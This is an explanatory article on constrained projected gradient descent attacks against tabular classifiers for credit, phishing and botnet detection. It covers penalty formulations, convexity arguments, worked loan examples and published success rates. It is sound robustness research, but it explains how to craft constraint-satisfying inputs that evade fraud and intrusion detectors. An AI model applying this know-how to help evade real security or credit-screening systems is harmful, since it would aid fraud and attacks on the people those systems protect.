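# Why differentiable penalties fail to enforce feature constraints in gradient attacks on tabular models

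## How constrained PGD turns feature rules into penalties

A tabular model classifies rows of named features. A row may describe a loan application by its amount, interest rate and term, or a web address by its length and number of slashes. Banks use these models to screen borrowers, and security teams use them to detect phishing links and botnet traffic.

Tabular models, like image classifiers, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which for tables are rows changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a fraud detector that misses a fraudulent payment when its amount changes from 100 to 101 euros. The attacker sets a perturbation budget, ε, in advance, which is the largest distance allowed between the original row and the changed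 one. For tables, the distance is usually the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets one feature move by half its range, or 25 features each move by a tenth of theirs.

Developers run such attacks on their own models and use the remaining accuracy to estimate robustness, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2022) introduced constrained PGD, or C-PGD, an attack for tables whose features obey rules. In the paper's experiments, C-PGD succeeded on fewer than one loan in ten and on none of the other datasets. The way it handles the rules explains why.

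### Gradient attacks on images and on tables

C-PGD extends projected gradient descent, PGD, a standard attack from research on image classifiers. PGD needs full access to the model, because it uses the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input. One iteration reads:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sgn( ∇ℓ(h(xₜ), y) ) )

Here h is the model, y is the correct label and ℓ is the classification loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The gradient ∇ℓ contains the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. The attack uses the sign of each rate to move every feature by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. It then applies Π, a projection that returns the row to the perturbation budget if the step has left it. Although PGD stands for "projected gradient descent", the attack increases the loss. After some iterations, the loss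 is often high enough that the model's prediction changes.

A photograph is still a photograph after this treatment. Each pixel can take any value between 0 and 1, so *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) counts clipping to that range as the only extra condition for images. If the budget is small, the picture also looks the same to a person.

The features of a loan record are more tightly constrained. An applicant cannot change a date of birth. The number of open accounts is a whole number and cannot exceed the total number of accounts. Total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt. PGD changes each of these features independently, so the result can describe a loan that could not exist. Software can detect such a record with a subtraction. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a robustness benchmark for tabular models, describes a setting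 in which a monitoring system quarantines any input that breaks a rule and returns a rejection.

An attack on a table therefore has to end inside the valid set, meaning all the rows that satisfy every feature constraint. Four kinds of constraint matter here. The attack can keep immutable features fixed by setting their part of the gradient to zero. Clipping enforces bounds on a single feature, as it does for pixels, and rounding enforces feature types. The fourth kind is relations between features, and the penalties of C-PGD exist mainly for these.

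### Three datasets and their rules

Most of the published evidence comes from three datasets, which the same research group at the University of Luxembourg prepared and annotated with rules.

LCLD is a credit-scoring dataset built from the public records of Lending Club, an American loan platform. The model predicts, at the time of the request, whether the borrower will repay. About 20% of the loans in the data ended in default. The researchers started with 151 raw features and kept 47, dropping those with too many missing values and those that could not be known at the time of the request. They treat 19 of the 47 as immutable because Lending Club controls them, and they set each feature's bounds to its minimum and maximum in the training data. The attacker is a loan applicant whom the model would reject.

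The phishing dataset, URL, holds 5,715 legitimate and 5,715 malicious web addresses. Its features count characters and substrings, measure lengths, and add information from outside services, such as page rank. CTU-13 holds network traffic from a Czech university campus, some of it from a botnet, a set of hijacked computers under one controller. Its features summarise packets, bytes and durations for a list of common ports, and an attacker can alter 432 of these features. Botnet traffic makes up 0.74% of the examples.

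| Dataset | Rows | Features | Relations between features | One of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 1,220,092 | 47 | 10 (3 linear, 7 non-linear) | The monthly instalment follows from amount, rate and term |
| URL | 11,430 | 63 | 14 (7 linear, 7 if-then) | If "http" occurs, so does at least one slash |
| CTU-13 | 198,128 | 756 | 360 (all linear) | The attacker cannot reduce the number of connections |

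The number of features and relations in LCLD varies between papers. Later versions of the dataset have 28 features and nine relations. In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues sort the nine by form: five equalities, two plain inequalities, one inequality rule joined with "and", and one rule that limits a feature to a list of values. So more than half of the credit rules hold only when two numbers match exactly. The linear rules of the other two datasets differ. A typical one for URL requires the host name to be no longer than the whole address, which leaves a wide range of valid lengths.

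### A small language for rules

C-PGD takes its rules in a formal language, so that a user can move the attack to a new domain by writing down the constraints and changing nothing else. The language has two layers. In the lower one are numeric expressions, written ψ:

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

An expression is a constant c, a feature f, two expressions joined by one of the four arithmetic operations, or xᵢ, the value that a feature had in the original row. The upper layer holds the constraints themselves, written ω:

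ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

A constraint compares two expressions (⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >), limits a feature to a list of values, or joins two constraints with "and" or "or". The botnet rules depend on the symbol xᵢ, which is a feature's value in the original row. For example, the rule "The attacker cannot reduce the number of connections" is written f ≥ xᵢ, where f is the number of connections in the changed row.

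Simonetto and colleagues then translate each construct into a penalty, a function that is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the size of the violation.

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A and B | penalty(A) + penalty(B) |
| A or B | min( penalty(A), penalty(B) ) |
| a ≤ b | max( 0, a − b ) |
| a < b | max( 0, a − b + τ ) |
| a = b | the absolute value of a − b |
| a ∈ {v₁, …, vₖ} | the smallest absolute value of a − vᵢ over the list |

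Here τ is a tiny positive number that keeps a strict inequality from counting as satisfied when both sides are equal. Swapping the two sides handles ≥ and >. The translation has no row for ≠, but a ≠ b can be written as "a < b or b < a".

Most of these penalties, as expected, measure how far an input is from satisfying a rule. A 30-character host name in a 25-character address gives a penalty of 5. If a loan term must be 36 or 60 months and the attack moves it to 40, the penalty is 4, the distance to the nearer allowed value.

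The constraint language has no "if", so a rule in the phishing data such as "if a > 0 then b > 0" has to be rewritten as "a ≤ 0 or b > 0", with the penalty min( max(0, a), max(0, τ − b) ). An address with two occurrences of "http" (a = 2) and no slash (b = 0) clearly breaks the rule. The first branch gives 2 and the second gives τ, so the penalty is only τ, which is close to zero. The penalty is this small because a slash count barely above zero would satisfy the formula, even though real slash counts are whole numbers.

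After the attack, a checker evaluates the same penalty functions and accepts the row as valid only if every one is exactly zero. Taken literally, this test rejects a loan whether its instalment is off by one cent or a thousand dollars, even though the larger error produces a penalty 100,000 times as large during the search.

### The objective and the update

A plain PGD attack had given Simonetto and colleagues no valid rows at all, and they concluded that the constraints had to enter the search itself. C-PGD therefore looks for the change δ that solves

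maximise ℓ(h(x + δ), y) − Σᵢ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The first term rewards misclassification, and the second subtracts the sum of all rule violations. The sum is unweighted, so each rule effectively has a penalty weight λ of 1, whatever its units. On the credit data, an instalment that is one dollar off adds as much to the penalty as one open account too many, if both features are in their natural units. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), a later attack on the same kind of problem, has explicit penalty variables for the separate constraints, so some rules can count for more than others. The unweighted sum has still stayed in use, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies it, through a successor of C-PGD, to a newer class of tabular models. MoEvA2, the evolutionary search attack that Simonetto and colleagues published together with C-PGD,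 also uses the summed penalty, but treats misclassification, distance and violation as three separate objectives instead of subtracting the penalty.

The update follows the pattern of PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( R( xₜ + α · sgn( ∇ℓ(h(xₜ), y) − Σᵢ ∇penalty(xₜ, ωᵢ) ) ) )

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

1. The attack starts from the original row, x₀ = x, which satisfies every rule because it describes a real object.
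2. It computes the gradient of the classification loss over the mutable features, as PGD does.
3. It computes the gradient of each penalty and subtracts all of them from the gradient of the loss.
4. It applies sgn to the result, multiplies by the step size α and adds this to the row. Under the L2 norm "sgn" is a misleading name: Simonetto and colleagues explain in 2023 that the function then divides the gradient by its own length, so that it keeps its direction and has length 1.
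5. The function R repairs the row: it overwrites features so that certain rules hold exactly.
6. The projection Π returns the row to the perturbation budget and to the bounds of each feature.

The step size shrinks on a fixed schedule, regardless of the attack's progress. Under the L2 norm, the scaling in the fourth step removes the effect of the combined gradient's size, so only the proportion between the loss and the penalties matters.

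The attack's first iteration is a plain PGD step, or very nearly one. At the original row, all penalties are zero. The penalty for an inequality that holds with room to spare also has zero gradient there, and the penalty for an equality is at the kink of its absolute value, where software normally takes the slope to be zero. The penalties start to affect the steps only once the row has left the valid set.

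### Which rules the gradient handles

The sum in the update covers only some of the rules. Simonetto and colleagues point out that the total penalty is in general non-convex, and they restrict the gradient to the convex penalties. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. They leave the non-convex rules to the repair function R.

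If a and b are linear in the features, then max(0, a − b) and |a − b| are convex, and so is any sum of such terms. Across the three datasets, this makes the penalties convex for all 360 botnet rules, seven of the 14 phishing rules and three of the ten credit rules. If-then rules and rules that list permitted values are excluded because their penalties take the minimum of convex functions, which is usually not convex. Products and quotients of features also break convexity, which excludes most of the non-linear credit rules.

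It is unclear how much this restriction helps. It simplifies the penalty term, but the objective also includes the neural network's loss, which is neither convex nor concave, so the problem as a whole remains just as irregular. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about which constraints become penalties. Its introduction puts differentiable constraints in the loss and leaves non-differentiable ones to a later correction, while its method section divides them by convexity. The two criteria classify the instalment rule differently.

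The descriptions of R differ too. In the 2023 preprint, R rounds whole-number features and repairs only rules of the form f = ψ, where a single feature equals an expression in the others. Simonetto and colleagues set this limit to avoid circular repairs, in which fixing one rule breaks another. An if-then rule does not have this form, so in that version it relies entirely on its penalty, which is in the gradient again because the sum there covers all the rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents repair at every iteration as a new component of CAPGD, an improved successor to C-PGD, but its formula for C-PGD already contains a repair operator. Results reported under the name C-PGD may therefore come from slightly different algorithms, which matters when comparing the papers.

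The projection comes after the repair in the 2022 formula but before it in the later ones. Projecting last always keeps the row within the budget, but pulling the row back towards the original can break a non-linear equality that the repair restored. A linear equality still holds, because every point on the straight line between two rows that satisfy it also satisfies it. If the repair comes last, the restored equality holds, but the row may end up outside the budget.

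### One loan worked by hand

The best-known credit rule is the formula for a loan with equal monthly payments, which the preprint of *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) includes among the LCLD constraints:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

I is the monthly instalment, L the loan amount, R the monthly interest rate (not the repair function) and T the number of months. For a loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months, (1.01)³⁶ is 1.43077, the fraction that multiplies L is 0.033214, and the instalment is 332.14 dollars.

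Suppose now that an attack raises L by 5%, to 10,500, and leaves the other three features alone. The formula gives an instalment of 348.75, while the record still has 332.14. The penalty for an equality is the absolute difference:

|332.14 − 348.75| = 16.61

Its gradient has one entry for each of the four features, here in natural units:

| Feature | Slope of the penalty | Direction that lowers the penalty |
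|---|---|---|
| Instalment I | −1 per dollar | up |
| Loan amount L | +0.0332 per dollar | down |
| Monthly rate R | +60 per percentage point | down |
| Term T | −8.06 per month | up |

Since C-PGD subtracts this gradient, the penalty pushes the instalment and the term up and the loan amount and the rate down. Raising the instalment by 16.61 dollars would satisfy the constraint, but so would lowering the loan by 500 dollars, which would undo the attack's initial change.

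The slope for the instalment is −1 whether the record is off by 16.61 dollars or one cent. The gradient of an absolute value gives the direction of the valid set but not its distance, so a step of fixed length can jump over the valid value and jump back on the next iteration. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), which tests another method on LCLD, instead sums the squares of six relational violations. For this loan, the squared penalty would be about 276, and its slope for the instalment would shrink from −33.2 to −0.02 as the error fell to one cent. Squaring therefore slows the search near the valid set, which avoids the jumping but means that small violations are corrected only weakly.

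The instalment penalty is smooth almost everywhere, but it is not convex. A convex penalty that never falls below zero has a convex valid set, so the average of two valid rows is always valid. The loan above is valid, and so is a loan of 20,000 dollars at 2% a month, also over 36 months, with an instalment of 784.66. Their average is a loan of 15,000 dollars at 1.5% with an instalment of 558.40. The formula gives 542.29 for that amount and rate, about 16 dollars less, so the average is not valid.

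Under the 2022 description, the gradient in the table never enters the update, and the repair function sets the instalment to 348.75 instead. The later formulas include the penalty in the sum, but this makes little difference if repair comes last in every iteration. The next iteration then starts with the equality satisfied, at the kink, where the penalty contributes nothing. In both versions, repair does nearly all the enforcement of rules of the form f = ψ. The soft penalty handles the inequalities, the if-then rules, the lists of allowed values and the equalities that can't be repaired by setting a single feature.

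(A purist might object that the rule language has no powers, only the four arithmetic operations. For a fixed term of 36 months one can write (1 + R)³⁶ as a long product. For a term that varies, the formula goes beyond the grammar.)

### Valid, misclassified, and both at once

Three rates describe how such an attack performs, each a share of the attacked rows. The valid rate, C in the tables of the 2022 paper, is the share of outputs that satisfy every constraint. The misclassified rate, M, is the share that the model gets wrong, whether or not they are valid. The joint rate, C&M, is the share that are both valid and misclassified, and only this rate measures success. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues added an explicit check that the output is also within the budget ε.

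C and M alone do not determine the joint rate. An attack can leave half of its rows almost untouched, so they stay valid and correctly classified, and push the other half far outside the valid set, where the model misclassifies them. Both rates are then 50%, and the joint rate is zero. In general, the joint rate is at most the smaller of C and M, and at least C + M − 100%. With C at 80% and M at 70%, it lies between 50% and 70%.

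The later papers mostly report robust accuracy (the model's accuracy under attack) instead, and they count an invalid output as a correct classification. For rows that the model classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy is therefore 100% minus the joint rate. Readers cannot tell from this figure alone whether a failed attack produced impossible rows or possible ones that the model still classified correctly.

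## How often constrained PGD returns invalid examples

The share of invalid outputs from C-PGD varies widely with the data and the version of the attack. On credit data, it was 38% in the original experiments and at most about 5% in a later run by the same group. On botnet data, it was 100%. Even where most outputs are valid, the attack often fails because the model classifies many of them correctly.

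### The original experiments

In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto and colleagues attacked two small neural networks, one for credit and one for botnet detection, each with three hidden layers. The credit network ranks borrowers only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.72 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking). The botnet network scores above 0.99. They started the attacks from rows in the class an attacker wants to escape, using 4,000 randomly chosen loans and all 389 botnet rows in the test set that the network had flagged.

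The L2 budget was 0.2 for credit data and 4 for botnet traffic. A budget of 4 is large enough for sixteen features to cross their whole range. C-PGD ran for 1,000 iterations.

| Dataset | Attack | Valid (%) | Misclassified (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| Credit | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |

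Passing PGD's outputs to a constraint solver did not yield a single success either. C-PGD did better on credit data only.

### Where the 4,000 loans ended up

C-PGD returns one output per loan, so the three credit rates determine how many loans ended in each state:

| | Misclassified | Correctly classified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 394 | 2,073 | 2,467 |
| Invalid | 487 | 1,046 | 1,533 |
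| Total | 881 | 3,119 | 4,000 |

More than half of the loans ended up valid and correctly classified, but every loan that the model classifies correctly starts in that state, and an attack that changed nothing would leave it there. The overall valid rate of 62% is therefore a poor measure of how well the penalties keep a loan valid once the attack has changed it. Among the 881 loans that fooled the model, only 45% were valid, compared with 66% of the rest.

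If validity and misclassification were independent, the joint rate would be the product of the two separate rates:

0.6168 × 0.2203 = 0.136, or 13.6%

The observed rate is 9.85%, about 150 loans fewer. With 4,000 loans, chance would typically shift this figure by only about half a percentage point, so the two aims do interfere, though mildly. The comparison does not identify the cause. The penalty gradient may be pulling rows back across the decision boundary, or the loans that need larger changes to fool the model may break more rules.

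More surprisingly, the misclassification rate barely differs, at 22.20% for PGD and 22.03% for C-PGD, or seven loans out of 4,000. On credit data, the penalties and repair therefore made many more outputs valid while barely reducing misclassification. But PGD was already weak without the constraints. With the same budget, MoEvA2, the evolutionary search attack, made the same network misclassify 99.90% of the loans and found a valid adversarial example for 97.48%.

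So valid adversarial examples existed for nearly all of these loans. Even if C-PGD had made all 487 of its invalid but misclassified loans valid without losing any misclassifications, its success rate would have risen only to 22.03%, so constraints alone can't account for most of the gap to MoEvA2.

### A different failure on botnet data

The botnet results look quite different. PGD fooled the network on every row, while C-PGD fooled it on 17.57%, about 68 of the 389 rows. Adding the constraints to the search therefore eliminated more than four fifths of the attack's misclassifications, and none of C-PGD's outputs was valid. Valid adversarial examples did exist, since MoEvA2 succeeded on every row.

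A valid rate of zero does not reveal how close the outputs came. A row that satisfies 359 of the 360 rules counts as invalid, just like a row that breaks them all. Suppose that each rule held for 98% of the outputs, independently of the others. The share of rows satisfying all 360 would then be 0.98³⁶⁰, or about 0.07%, which is less than one row in 389. The penalties may therefore have worked for most rules and still left no valid rows. (The botnet rules share features, so their violations are unlikely to be independent, and the true relation between the two rates will differ.)

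### More iterations, larger budgets and extra rules

Simonetto and colleagues checked whether C-PGD had simply stopped too early.

| Iterations | Success on credit data (%) | Success on botnet data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.88 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 9.85 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 10.75 | 0.00 |

Each doubling of the iterations raised C-PGD's success rate on credit data by a little under one percentage point, or fewer than 40 loans. If this rate continued, which is not guaranteed, C-PGD would need about twelve more doublings, or some eight million iterations, to reach a 22% success rate. Extra iterations made no difference on botnet data.

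Larger budgets did not help much either. On credit data, the success rate of C-PGD levelled off at a budget of 0.1, half the one used in the main experiment, and remained flat up to 0.4. On botnet data, five budgets from 0.5 to 8 gave similar results. The largest is 29% of the greatest possible distance between two rows, so the attack probably did not fail because the budget was too small.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* also tested a defence that adds binary features to the credit data, each computed from a pair of existing features. The new feature is 1 if exactly one of the pair is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise. An attack that pushes only one of the pair across its average must also flip the new feature, or the row becomes invalid. This relation is not differentiable. With these added constraints and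 a network retrained on the enlarged rows, the success rate of C-PGD fell from 9.85% to zero, which the paper attributes to a failure to satisfy the constraints. MoEvA2 still succeeded on 80.43% of the loans, so many valid adversarial examples remained.

### Five architectures in 2024

The original experiments included phishing data but no C-PGD result for it. The phishing model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradient for C-PGD to follow. An attack designed for random forests ignored the feature constraints but still returned valid rows for 84.23% of the phishing addresses, and 8.50% were both valid and misclassified. The same attack produced no valid rows on credit data, so the phishing constraints are evidently much easier to satisfy by accident.

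The first published C-PGD figures for phishing that belong to a peer-reviewed paper came in 2024, when Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack on five neural architectures for tables. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, the mechanism behind transformer models. RLN learns how strongly to regularise its weights, STG learns which features to use, and VIME first trains on unlabelled rows. The study also added WiDS, a dataset on the survival of intensive-care patients, with 186 features and 30 linear rules. C-PGD ran for ten iterations with a budget of 0.5 on every dataset. Each cell below gives the accuracy before and after the attack, in per cent:

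| Architecture | Phishing | Credit | Botnet | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 91.9 | 69.5 → 69.5 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 92.8 | 68.3 → 68.3 | 97.8 → 97.8 | 77.5 → 77.3 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 90.7 | 67.0 → 67.0 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 72.3 → 71.5 |
| STG | 93.3 → 93.3 | 66.4 → 66.4 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 77.6 → 77.5 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 88.5 | 67.4 → 67.4 | 96.1 → 96.1 | 79.7 → 76.0 |

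C-PGD had no measurable effect on credit or botnet data. Its best result was against TabNet on phishing data, where it succeeded on about 5% of the addresses the model had classified correctly. C-PGD found valid adversarial examples for 132 original rows across all datasets and architectures, with five random seeds. CAPGD, its successor, succeeded on all 132 and on thousands more.

LowProFool, an older gradient attack that does not support relations between features, is a useful baseline. It succeeded on three rows in total. On credit data, it lowered TabTransformer's accuracy from 69.5% to 69.2%, a very slightly larger drop than the attack built to handle the constraints achieved, although LowProFool ran for 20,000 iterations.

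We can't tell from robust accuracy how many of C-PGD's failures were invalid rows. *CaFA* (2025), which introduces a competing attack, reports C-PGD's misclassification and validity rates separately. In one test, with rules in the form of database constraints, C-PGD fooled the model on 99.36% of rows, but only 3.70% of its outputs were valid and 3.40% were both valid and misclassified. This is the reverse of the original credit result, where validity was common and misclassification was rare. Given the two separate rates, the joint rate had to lie between 3.06% and 3.70%, so these figures provide little evidence on whether fooling the model and satisfying the constraints interfere with each other.

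### Conflicting results on credit data

C-PGD's reported success rate on credit data was 9.85% in 2022 and zero in 2024. In a 2023 preprint from the same group, Simonetto and colleagues also ran C-PGD for ten iterations with a budget of 0.5, on three of the five architectures, and it worked far better. It reduced RLN's accuracy on credit data from 68.1% to 1.9%. On phishing data, it reduced TabTransformer's accuracy from 93.6% to 21.8%, whereas the 2024 paper reports a fall from the same starting accuracy to only 91.9%.

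| | 2022 | 2023 preprint | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Budget (L2) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model | Plain network with three hidden layers | RLN, VIME, TabTransformer | The same three, plus STG and TabNet |
| Credit features | 47 | 28 | 28 |
| Success on credit data | 9.85% | 97% (RLN), 79% (VIME), 17% (TabTransformer) | 0% for all five |

The success rates for 2023 and 2024 are shares of the loans that the model classified correctly before the attack. The number of iterations, the budget, the architecture and the dataset version all changed between the 2022 and 2024 results. The 2024 attack should have been easier because of its larger budget and harder because it ran fewer iterations. The 2023 and 2024 results have the same settings in the table, so the gap between them must have another cause, possibly the implementation. The section on the optimiser discusses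 this gap further.

The preprint also lists how often the credit outputs satisfied each rule in attacks on TabTransformer. C-PGD's outputs always satisfied seven of the nine rules, including all five equalities, which its repair step can enforce exactly. The other two, both inequalities, held for 96% and 99% of the outputs, so at most 5% of the outputs broke any rule. Yet the attack succeeded on only 17% of the loans, so more than three quarters of the outputs must have satisfied all nine rules and still failed to fool the model.

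Simonetto and colleagues also ran the attack without any knowledge of the rules. On credit data, it never succeeded against any of the three architectures. On phishing data, RLN kept an accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 21.7% when the attack knew the 14 rules. Knowing the rules made much less difference against VIME, whose accuracy was 57.0% when the attack lacked them and 54.7% when it had them.

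Only the botnet results agree across the three papers. The preprint tested budgets from 0.25 to 1, and C-PGD did not lower any botnet model's accuracy at any of them.

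## The view that the penalty gradients work against one another

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* attributes C-PGD's failure on botnet data to the number of constraints. Each of the 360 constraints adds a term to the function that the attack differentiates. According to the paper, these terms contribute "diverse, non-co-linear, or even opposed gradients" that hinder the search. It cites similar observations about multi-label and multi-task models as support, but reports no measured angles between gradients for any dataset.

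### Conflict within a single step

At each iteration, C-PGD adds up one direction for the loss and one for each of the k rules:

d = u₀ + u₁ + … + uₖ, where u₀ = ∇ℓ and uᵢ = −∇penalty(x, ωᵢ)

The vector u₀ is the direction that raises the classification loss fastest, and uᵢ is the direction that reduces the violation of rule i fastest. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

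cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) = uᵢ · uⱼ / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖) < 0

When the descent directions of two penalty terms point partly against each other, a small step along one undoes some of the progress along the other. If the whole step d has a negative dot product with uᵢ, the descent direction for rule i, then a small step along d makes the violation of rule i worse. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) uses the name "conflict-free cone" for the set of directions that have no negative product with any of the terms' descent directions.

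By this definition, gradients can be diverse and non-collinear without conflicting. Two rules that share no features have perpendicular gradients, with a cosine of zero, and a small step along their sum reduces both violations. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. With the 432 features that a botnet attacker can change, the typical cosine would be about 0.05 in magnitude. Linear rules therefore conflict seriously only when they share features and push them in opposite directions.

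A large number of rules can slow the attack even if their gradients don't conflict. Under the L2 norm, all the terms share a step of fixed length. If 100 violated rules have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the step moves a tenth of its length in each rule's direction. With 360 rules, it moves about 5%. This may be the best version of the paper's argument, since it doesn't depend on the gradients being opposed.

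A small example shows the added effect of opposing penalty gradients. Suppose a traffic record contains the smallest (s), mean (m) and largest (l) packet sizes, scaled between 0 and 1. The rules are s ≤ m and m ≤ l, and the original row is (0.45, 0.50, 0.55). Both penalties start at zero, so the first step follows the loss alone. If the loss rises fastest when s increases and l decreases, a step of length 0.21 leads to (0.60, 0.50, 0.40), which breaks both rules by 0.10.

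In the second iteration, the penalties take effect:

| Term | s | m | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rule s ≤ m | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Rule m ≤ l | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair of directions has a cosine of −0.5, and together they cancel exactly. The search stops at an invalid row. (With a steeper loss the row would move further out, and with a flatter one it would move back, so the outcome also depends on the penalty weights.)

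Without the loss, the two rules' directions sum to (−1, 0, +1). Moving s down and l up by 0.10 each gives (0.50, 0.50, 0.50), which is valid. The two penalties still conflict, since one pushes m up and the other pushes it down, but this does no harm because m did not need to move. In this example, only the loss prevents the search from satisfying both rules.

### Convex penalties cannot trap each other

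The same holds for any number of convex penalties. Let P(x) be their sum and let x* be any valid row, so P(x*) = 0. A convex function never falls below its tangent, which gives

0 = P(x*) ≥ P(x) + ∇P(x) · (x* − x)

and therefore

−∇P(x) · (x* − x) ≥ P(x)

If x is invalid, the right-hand side is positive, so the gradient can't be zero and the direction of descent is less than 90° from the direction to x*. (At a kink, the inequality holds for every slope between those on either side.) P therefore has no false minimum, meaning a point where the total violation is still positive but no small change reduces it. This is true no matter how many of the individual gradients oppose one another.

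The argument holds only if at least one valid row exists, and the original row that an attack starts from is always valid. That row is also within the perturbation budget and has the right values for all immutable features. The budget, the bounds and the fixed features are convex restrictions, so they don't create false minima for convex penalties either. They may still put every valid adversarial example out of reach. The argument also guarantees only that the search finds a valid row, which the model may classify correctly.

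However, opposed penalties can make the descent very slow. For example, if two features x and y must satisfy −0.01x ≤ y ≤ 0.01x, the valid rows form a thin wedge, and the gradients of the two rules are almost exactly opposed, with a cosine of −0.9998. Suppose a row starts at x = 0 and y = 0.005 and moves in steps of length 0.01. It breaks only the upper rule, so the first step moves it down to y = −0.005, where it breaks only the lower rule. The second step moves it back up. Each step raises x by just 0.0001, so the row becomes valid only after 5,000 steps, when x reaches 0.5. A first step of half the length would have made the row valid immediately. Shorter steps solve this problem, and C-PGD shortens its steps over time.

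This explanation was proposed for the botnet experiment, where opposed penalties may have slowed the search but could not have trapped it by themselves, because the 2022 algorithm puts only convex penalties into the gradient. This is true whether 34 of the 360 botnet rules are non-linear, as the 2022 paper reports, or all of them are linear, as in later descriptions of the dataset. When Simonetto and colleagues passed PGD's botnet outputs to a constraint solver, the solver found a valid row for every one, and the network classified all of these rows correctly. This suggests that the rules conflict more with the loss than with one another.

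### Ways in which the search can get stuck

The classification loss is the most obvious cause, since every published version of the attack includes it. C-PGD comes to rest wherever

∇ℓ = Σᵢ ∇penalty(x, ωᵢ)

and the convexity argument says nothing about whether such a row is valid. The loss of a neural network is not concave, so it can also have local peaks of its own, where the attack stalls even without any rules.

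Steps that use only the signs of the gradient's entries can get stuck even on convex penalties. Suppose one rule requires a = b and another requires the average of a and b to be at most 0.3. At the row (0.52, 0.48), the penalties add up to |a − b| + (a + b)/2 − 0.3, and the gradient is (1.5, −0.5). A sign-based descent step of 0.04 therefore lowers a and raises b, which gives (0.48, 0.52). There the signs are reversed, so the next step returns to (0.52, 0.48), and the average stays at 0.50 indefinitely. Shortening the steps does not help unless one lands exactly on a = b. Steps of length 0.04 along the gradient itself would each reduce the average by about 0.013 and satisfy the second rule after 16 steps.

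*Gradient-Update Mismatch* gives a related example for optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately. With gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1), the direction (1, −0.5) conflicts with neither. Multiplying its entries by 0.1 and 10 gives (0.1, −5), which conflicts with the second gradient because their dot product is −4.9. The published C-PGD results use L2 steps, which keep the gradient's direction, so neither of these problems can explain them. An attack that limits the largest change to any feature would use true sign steps and could have the first problem.

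### False minima from "or" rules

Non-convex rules can create false minima even without the loss. The penalty for "A or B" is the smaller of the two violations, so gradient descent moves only toward the nearest branch. This is harmless if the search can satisfy either branch, but it can trap the search when another rule forbids the nearest one.

Suppose a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months, and a second rule requires at least four years. If the second rule measures the term T in years, its penalty is max(0, 4 − T/12). Only a 60-month term is valid:

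| Term in months | Penalty for "36 or 60" | Penalty for "at least four years" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 46 | 10 | 0.17 | 10.17 |
| 48 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack starts from a valid 60-month loan, and the loss shortens the term to 46 months, where the nearest permitted value is 36. The first penalty pushes the term down with a slope of 1, while the second pushes it up with a slope of 1/12, so the term falls to 36 months and stays there, with a total penalty of 1. To return to 60, it would have to pass 48, where the penalty is 12.

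Immutable features cause no false minima when the rules are convex, but they can when a rule contains "or". The earlier phishing rule, that an address with "http" must contain a slash, is written as "a ≤ 0 or b > 0", where a is the "http" count and b is the slash count. If the attack has raised a to 2 while b is zero, the nearest branch is b > 0, so the penalty's whole gradient falls on b. If b is immutable, the attack sets that part of the gradient to zero, which leaves no gradient at all. Reducing a to zero would satisfy the rule, but the penalty has no slope in that direction.

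### False minima from ratios

The penalty for a ratio rule such as a/b ≤ 2 is not convex, but when b is positive, it can be added to a sum of convex penalties without creating a false minimum. The rule is then equivalent to a ≤ 2b, and moving in a straight line from any invalid row to a valid one reduces the violation from the start.

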